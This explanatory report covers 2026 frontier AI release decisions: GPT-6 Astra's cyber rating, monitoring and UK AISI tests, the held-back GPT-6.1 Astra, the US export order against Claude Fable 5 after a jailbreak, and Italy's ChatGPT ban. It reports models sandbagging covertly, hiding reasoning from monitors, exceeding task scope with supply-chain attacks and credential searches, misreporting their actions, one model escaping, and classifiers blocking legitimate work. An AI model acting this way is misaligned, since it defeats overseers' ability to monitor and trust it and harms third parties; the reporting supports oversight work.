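Irregular, an outside evaluator, found a similar improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes its tests on current commercial software and hardware, in which the model had to work out for itself how to break in. Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI's rating doesn't require a model to succeed against every target, and the company chose the more cautious interpretation of its evidence.

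OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Two days earlier it had declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public therefore learned that a Critical model existed two days before its release, and got the detailed test results only once it was on sale.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to add more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refused harmful hacking requests, with classifiers as a second barrier, and accounts that seemed riskier faced stricter limits. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

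OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before continuing, while a task sent through its developer interface would stop.

### Better behaved but harder to monitor

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested partly on the model's good behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. But it also acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, it could do so without being caught.

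OpenAI wrote in the system card that it "would likely be unable to catch" Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly, Transformer reported. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

OpenAI replied that its findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions overall. It is reasonable to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, but a model that can hide its reasoning may also look better behaved than it is. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* similarly argues that some of the apparent improvements may be warning signs.

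Undetected sandbagging could not have made Astra's hacking rating too low, because the rating was already at the top level. It could still make a model seem less dangerous than it is in the other two categories, or safer to leave unsupervised.

### UK AISI's simulation

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the model for such an attack, and the targets were outside its task. Astra was more likely to carry one out than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, Mint reported.

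The results look very different from those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where Astra did better than its predecessor on tests of whether it respects limits.

| Behaviour in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |

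The missing classifiers don't explain the difference, because OpenAI also ran the tests in the table without its production safeguards. The difference may be partly due to ability. A weaker model might try an attack and fail, so the number of completed attacks can rise even if the new model is no more willing to attack. Users would still have reason to worry, because their agents could compromise other people's software more often.

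The tests also covered different situations. OpenAI's hacking test used two planted targets, and a model can learn to leave one kind of target alone without staying within limits everywhere. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that a test with no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

In a simulation of work inside OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

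UK AISI published its results on 28 September, 25 days after the release, but OpenAI had known earlier that Astra sometimes went beyond its task. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports, based on the system card, that this happened in a minority of cases in UK AISI's tests, even when the testers had made the limits explicit. OpenAI's managers apparently judged that the classifiers and monitoring would be enough in real use. UK AISI could inform that decision but not block it.

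### The standard OpenAI had not written

OpenAI had no Critical models when it revised its framework in April 2025. It wrote that it expected to update the framework again before it had one, but it did not. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising safeguards for Astra instead of applying standards it had already set.

OpenAI had partly answered this in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to add its new safeguards to the framework. On 1 September it maintained that Astra met the framework's existing test because its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

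Whether OpenAI broke its rules depends on how one reads them. The company only "expected" to make the update, which is weaker than a promise. The instruction to halt development is firmer, and some work on Astra continued throughout August. On a generous reading, OpenAI still specified its safeguards just in time, because it had not yet rated Astra Critical in August and had publicly described the new controls by the time it did.

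The coalition is right about the rule's purpose, though. A company should decide how safe a Critical model must be before it has one ready to sell, because afterwards it has a strong reason to choose a standard the model can meet. OpenAI's August and September posts describe what it did to protect Astra, but not what test result would have kept the model from release, so outsiders cannot check whether Astra passed, even though they can confirm that OpenAI worked hard on safety.

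Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI with promising a revision, but pointed out that the company made the promise in response to a serious incident. By early December there was no sign of a finished revision. Outsiders also have little power to enforce the duty to halt because, the coalition found, OpenAI left it out of the Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to comply with California and EU law.

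### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not go ahead with the launch.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty about its own actions and on staying within its authorised scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint reported that it sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe.

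GPT-6.1 Astra showed less of what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. Jain said that OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, and that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar".

An invented example illustrates the trade-off. An agent has to finish a sales report but cannot open one of the files. A lazy model gives up, and a good one asks for access. A model that has learned only to finish the job may find a colleague's password and use it. If it then leaves this out of its summary, the user has no reason to check, so the two faults are worse together than either would be alone.

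OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. It did not claim that the model had reached a new level of dangerous ability, and its reasons had little to do with the thresholds that had governed GPT-6 Astra's release. In May 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability as problems that could block a launch. GPT-6.1 is the clearest known case of OpenAI keeping that promise.

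Some scepticism is reasonable, because the news came out a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when restraint was good publicity. OpenAI might also have been making excuses for a disappointing model, although it said GPT-6.1 was better at persisting with difficult work, one of the main things customers want from an agent. Calling its own product deceptive would be an odd way to hide poor performance.

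### Who decided, and where the model stood in December

Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that researchers at the company had raised the concerns. Jain explained the decision publicly, but neither OpenAI nor the news reports named the person who made it. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had designated. The reports do not mention any role for the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, so it is unclear whether anyone had to overrule a manager who wanted to launch.

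OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1's test scores. The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the results its successor had to match, but nobody outside the company knows how far short GPT-6.1 fell. GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard. On coding tasks designed to tempt models into dishonesty, it misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already sold. GPT-6.1 could therefore have been less honest than GPT-6 Astra and still more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol. In that case OpenAI was raising its standard, but outsiders cannot tell without the scores.

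Several reports also mentioned OpenAI's training pause, which lasted until 1 October. That was a separate decision, made because a different model escaped onto the internet on 20 September. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had given staff 30 minutes to resolve its most serious alerts, though it may not have put this one in that category.

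News organisations described GPT-6.1 as delayed, shelved or scrapped. "Delayed" was reasonable in September, because OpenAI planned to train the base model further and might have released the result under the same name. Instead, it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said OpenAI had scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards, but did not report whether the two versions shared a base model. GPT-6.1 was still unreleased at the start of December, so it counts as a blocked release.

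For customers, the effect was closer to a delay. They waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. The delay was still commercially awkward for OpenAI, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the meantime and was about to go public.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in hacking and High in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also the company's first public model rated High for speeding up AI research. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a model for everyday work, costs a quarter as much as the new Astra and also reached Critical in hacking. OpenAI was selling it eleven weeks after releasing its first Critical model.

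## The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 and its request over GPT-5.6

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided for themselves when to release Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In June 2026 the US government intervened in two other launches. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. The order carried criminal penalties, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers before releasing it to the public. OpenAI agreed, although the request had no legal force.

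### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, ten days before the administration acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a voluntary approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

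Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and help choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

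Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that, under the order, a developer may decline to share a model early but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. The agency doesn't have to tell the developer the result.

The order also states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing AI models. This doesn't stop a department from using a power it already has under another law, although a White House official later cited the passage as proof that companies need no permission. The order's general provisions preserve departments' existing powers and rule out using the order as grounds for a lawsuit. Anthropic could therefore complain that the administration had contradicted its own policy, but it could not ask a court to enforce that policy.

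### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic says it spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, with help from the US government, UK AISI and private testers.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Its warning reached the government, but accounts of what happened next differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official similarly said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic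 to pause. Anthropic did not mention any such request in its public statement on 12 June, and called the dispute a misunderstanding.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He prohibited the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company disabled both models for every customer that night and left its older ones running.

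### How an export rule switched off a model at home

US export law covers technical information as well as goods. If a company in California gives controlled technology to an engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

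The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually sets export controls by publishing a rule and inviting comments. It can move faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. These letters take effect at once. The department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

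Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

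The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time. The problem was even harder with business customers, who had built Claude into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a request might come from an automated program, with nothing to show which employee had triggered it, and that companies would have had to trace all these connections. Because any mistake could bring penalties, shutting down was the only safe way to comply that evening.

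Restricting access by nationality fit the law better than it addressed the danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak without a licence, while a British hospital's security team could not have used the model for defence. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, US citizens could have kept using Fable 5 under the order with the flaw still in place.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user sees only answers. According to Mayer Brown, BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that legislators thought Commerce did not yet have that power.

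Commerce could reply that access may gradually give away the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a method known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak. The deemed-export rule specifically excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it.

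Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government. He argues that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify restricting dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the entire models. The military intelligence rule is also a poor basis for a worldwide ban, because it covers only certain countries. Commerce's case for controlling every conversation was much weaker than its case for controlling the weights, which was plausible.

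Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledges that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, something its safeguards should have prevented. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

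Anthropic repeated the work with other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If this is correct, the order denied foreign users help that they could still get elsewhere, including from a Chinese developer.

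Anthropic also argues that it designed its safeguards to fail in this limited way before they failed in a dangerous one. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which created a safety margin around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within this margin. A more serious one unlocks a specific harmful ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of them. Anthropic classifies the Amazon technique as minor and says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

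This is a good argument about the examples in Amazon's report, but it doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. An attacker who had found one gap in the safeguards might have been able to widen it. Tests on weaker models show that the known results were ordinary, but not what else the technique might have produced from a stronger model.

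More than 80 cybersecurity executives sided with Anthropic and called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to Spencer Fane. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", but neither he nor Commerce published a test to support this.

The government may have had other evidence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentioned a possible fear that a group linked to China would reach Mythos through the exploit, but warned that this rested on anonymous sources. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This is the type of risk that the regulation requires, but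 he did not say which facts had persuaded him that it existed.

### A new classifier, and what CAISI thought of it

Anthropic fixed the problem by training another classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, users are notified and the request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8.

The figure applies to only one jailbreak technique. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and catch people who use them.

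Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Attacks are rare compared with ordinary coding, so even a small error rate can interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Days after the model returned, some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and blocked questions about basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

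CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards in place before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Law firms and news sites repeated this assessment, but it comes from Anthropic, the company CAISI was testing.

If Anthropic has summarised CAISI's view correctly, the original order is harder to explain. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI. Perhaps CAISI took a harsher view in early June, or Commerce worried more about who might attack the safeguards than about how strong they were. CAISI could clear this up by publishing what it found and when.

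Anthropic is therefore the only source for the claims about weaker models, the 99% block rate and CAISI's opinion. The government has said even less publicly, mainly in the executive order, Kessler's testimony and short statements by Lutnick on X. Bloomberg, not Commerce, published the letter of 12 June, and journalists also obtained the later letters.

### The models return, with conditions

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

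Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company's announcement of 30 June contained four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test its fixes.
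- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The announcement is not a contract, and Anthropic described the fourth commitment as voluntary. But Lutnick's letter of 30 June gives some of these promises more weight. It lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them.

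These are conditions for staying on the market, even if no court would enforce them as a contract. Neither side has published the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach. Anthropic could keep every promise and still face controls again, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change".

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. The administration cited security concerns and was still building its system for testing new models. It had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

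OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 with about 20 companies on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Officials therefore had a say over which businesses could use a commercial product first, and those businesses gained an advantage over competitors that had to wait.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. It also objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others who needed them (quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). It agreed to the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

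CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and two days later the company released GPT-5.6 to the public. A White House official rejected the "green light" description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

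That is hard to reconcile with what the people involved said. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman spoke of an approval process involving Lutnick and other senior officials. Lutnick had written a week earlier that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
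|---|---|---|
| When it came | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who made it | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
| Who had access at first | No customers | About 20 approved companies |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 13 days, from preview to public release |
| What ended it | Lutnick withdrew the controls, with conditions | OpenAI launched after more government testing |

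The request did much less damage than the order because OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new product, while Anthropic's lost one they had already started to build into their work. A government that wants to test a model should do so before people depend on it, and the OpenAI case shows that this doesn't have to take long.

A request can be harder to challenge than an order. Anthropic's customer could sue because Commerce had issued a legal document under a specific law. OpenAI had only a request, which it had agreed to, and its excluded customers had even less to contest. OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI could legally have refused,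 but it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

### Ninety minutes' notice and no stated standard

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving officials the power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that this order met none of those conditions.

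Anthropic got very short notice, even if the government did raise the problem with it beforehand, and its customers got no warning. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

Commerce did not set a standard that Anthropic or anyone else could follow. Anthropic argued that every AI developer's safeguards are open to some narrow jailbreak, so if one were enough to justify a recall, companies could hardly release any new models. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same abilities and whether his department had tested them. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

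Anthropic had no clear way to appeal. It could apply for licences or go to court, but Commerce had not said how it would judge applications, and a lawsuit might have taken longer than the shutdown. Spencer Fane found that the letter ending the controls did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce imposed them again. Kessler testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review because "is informed" letters don't require one. Ordinary export licence applications, by contrast, also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

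The government didn't publish its reasons, which made it easier to suspect a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were concerned about powerful models more broadly, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

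The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. Fable 5 was already public, and a jailbreak can spread online within hours. A hearing or public comment period would have given attackers time to use the flaw, and might have helped them find it. Sacks called the order a reluctant last resort, saying Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. If Anthropic did refuse to act on a credible warning, the government needed some way to compel it, and export law was available.

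Urgency can justify sending a letter on a Friday evening with few details, but not keeping the reasons secret for weeks once Anthropic had disabled the models and nobody could use the jailbreak. Commerce could have published a summary of the evidence within days, without describing the technique, and said what Anthropic had to fix.

The order also covered more than the reported problem. Amazon's report concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and only selected defenders could use it, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence of the danger of Mythos 5. Yet those defenders lost access for at least two weeks. Martijn Rasser argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States has only blunt tools because it lacks a trusted process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies for them (Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing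 Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Commerce could have chosen a proportionate remedy here by telling Anthropic to send suspicious security requests to an older model until it had fixed the flaw, which is close to what the company eventually did.

Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Foreign customers lost a product because of a private letter between an American company and its government, though they had done nothing wrong and had no say.

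### Launches since July

The June executive order was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements with a regular process. An official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished. But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

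Some secrecy makes sense, because developers who knew the exact hacking tests could train their models to do well or badly on them, and the tests might reveal weaknesses in government systems. But publishing the deadlines, the right to respond to a finding and the names of the officials who decide would not help an attacker. Without that information, a smaller developer can't know what the government expects.

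The largest companies have continued to cooperate. OpenAI said in August that government agencies would test GPT-6 Astra, and Google gave officials early access to its models before it released Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies also released their models to selected users first, although they presented this as their own decision. By early December there was no sign that Commerce had issued another export order against a model.

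This could mean early testing is working, since officials can raise a problem before the public uses a model. It could also mean companies agree to restrictions in private to avoid an order. The government's test results would help distinguish these explanations, but neither the companies nor CAISI routinely explains what officials asked for or what changed. In September, the White House moved further towards self-policing with a voluntary accord, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Commerce, however, kept its right to restrict Anthropic's models again.

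## ChatGPT in Italy and Grok's image tool: regulators acting under older laws

The US Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to get Fable 5 off the market. Three years earlier, Italy had stopped ChatGPT with a privacy law that was better suited to the purpose. In January 2026, several governments used existing online content laws against the image tool in xAI's chatbot Grok. Legislators wrote these laws to govern personal data and websites, so each regulator had to find something in the AI product that its law covered.

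### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed subscribers' payment information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

The Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data and to tell people what it does with the data. Article 58 lets a national authority limit or ban the processing, though it doesn't mention products. A chatbot has to process what users type in order to answer them, so OpenAI could not both obey the order and keep serving Italians.

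In its announcement, which VareseNews (2023) reproduced, the Garante objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, but also that it had not told people it was collecting their data. The Garante also pointed out that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the company did not check anyone's age, so children could get answers unsuitable for them.

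The authority's president issued the order alone, as an urgent measure, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). He didn't need to show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Anyone could confirm that the sign-up page had no age check, whereas the tests behind the decisions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra required specialists and access to the model.

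OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply. It blocked access from Italy and promised to cooperate, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes by the end of the month, and on 28 April ChatGPT came back. OpenAI had:

- published an explanation of what personal data it used for training
- given people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to that use
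- offered to delete false information about a person, since it could not reliably correct it
- asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or were over 13 and had a parent's consent

These changes were modest. A child could lie about their age, and OpenAI did not have to retrain the model, although the Garante's main complaint was about its training data. The block kept Italians from using ChatGPT for four weeks but did not remove their data from the model. Still, within a month the Garante got an American company to give people information and rights it had not offered before.

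### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante took much longer to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, the first under the GDPR over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users. It also ordered the company to run a media campaign explaining how it trains its models. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

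A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explained that the court based its judgment almost entirely on one procedural point. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no EU base when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, but it set one up in Ireland before the Garante imposed the fine.

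The court overturned OpenAI's entire fine but did not clear the company of the privacy violations. It held that Italy had no right to judge them, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) pointed out when the full reasoning came out in May. OpenAI's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, presented the ruling as a landmark victory in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

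The annulment came almost three years after ChatGPT had returned to Italy, too late to undo the four-week block. An emergency order can therefore work even if the regulator later loses in court. That power is a good reason to require regulators to publish their grounds at once, as the Garante did and the Commerce Department did not.

### Bard, Meta AI and DeepSeek

The one-stop-shop rule also explains why Ireland handled the next two cases. Google and Meta have their European headquarters there, so they answer to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

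Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023. On 13 June Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed that it had not received a detailed briefing or seen a data protection impact assessment, a company's analysis of the privacy risks of a new service. Google postponed the launch and released Bard in the EU on 13 July, with more explanation and more control for users. It also agreed to report to the DPC after three months. The DPC had no power to license chatbots, but it could fine Google, which gave the company good reason to avoid a dispute at launch.

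Meta's delay lasted longer. In June 2024 the company was about to train its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of European adults. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and on 14 June Meta agreed to pause the training at the DPC's request. Meta said that without European data its assistant, Meta AI, would be second-rate in Europe, and postponed the launch there. In March 2025 it launched a limited version, using a model it had not trained on European users' data. The DPC's request had concerned the training, so Meta itself was responsible for at least part of the assistant's nine-month delay.

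DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no EU headquarters, so Italy was free to act. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

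The Garante had much less influence over DeepSeek, which rejected its authority, than over OpenAI, which wanted to return to the Italian market. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy with enough computing power could run a copy that sent no data to China. Running a local copy would have met the Garante's privacy concern, but it would not have addressed the risks of a dangerous model.

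### Privacy grounds and safety grounds

Privacy regulators check whether a company may use people's data and has told them about it, while safety regulators assess what the product will do to people. A chatbot trained entirely on licensed text could pass a privacy review and still help someone build a weapon. A harmless chatbot could also fail that review because its maker copied personal data without permission.

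In the Bard, Meta AI and DeepSeek cases, the authorities objected to missing documents, the use of people's posts and the handling of users' data. They did not claim that the assistants were dangerous to use, so these cases were not safety stops.

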